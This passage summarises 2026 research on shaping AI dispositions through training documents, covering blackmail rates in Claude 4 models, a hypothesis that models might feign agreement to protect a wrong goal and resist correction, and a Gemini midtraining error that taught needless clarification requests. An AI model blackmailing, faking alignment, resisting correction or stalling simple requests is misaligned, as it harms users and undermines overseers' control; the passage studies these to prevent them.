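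*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mostly to gaps in safety training, where a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such training persisted through reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, examples of an AI declining to do harm reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

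OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success with some of Tice and colleagues' documents. Researchers gave the documents to a model similar to o4-mini and then trained it to reason. Good and bad documents still produced different answers to questions like those in the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, and the researchers found no significant effect in tasks where the model acted on its own. They used only fictional scenarios and left out safety training, so the model had no later examples of good conduct for the documents to explain.

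Tice and colleagues suggest a further reason to act early. A model that starts post-training with good dispositions may be less likely to pick up a wrong goal and then feign agreement to protect it. Nobody has tested this yet. If this is right, intervening early would avoid the resistance that an agent with a settled goal has reason to put up.

Early intervention is hard to get right. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that weeks of work on midtraining for Gemini 3 Flash produced no positive result and often damaged the model's abilities. Early models could state the intended traits before they reliably acted on them. The final version improved most safety results.

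One of their mistakes came from example conversations in which the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers then built a tool that searches a whole dataset for patterns that appear too often. It lets them catch this kind of error before training, without knowing how the model will store what it learns.
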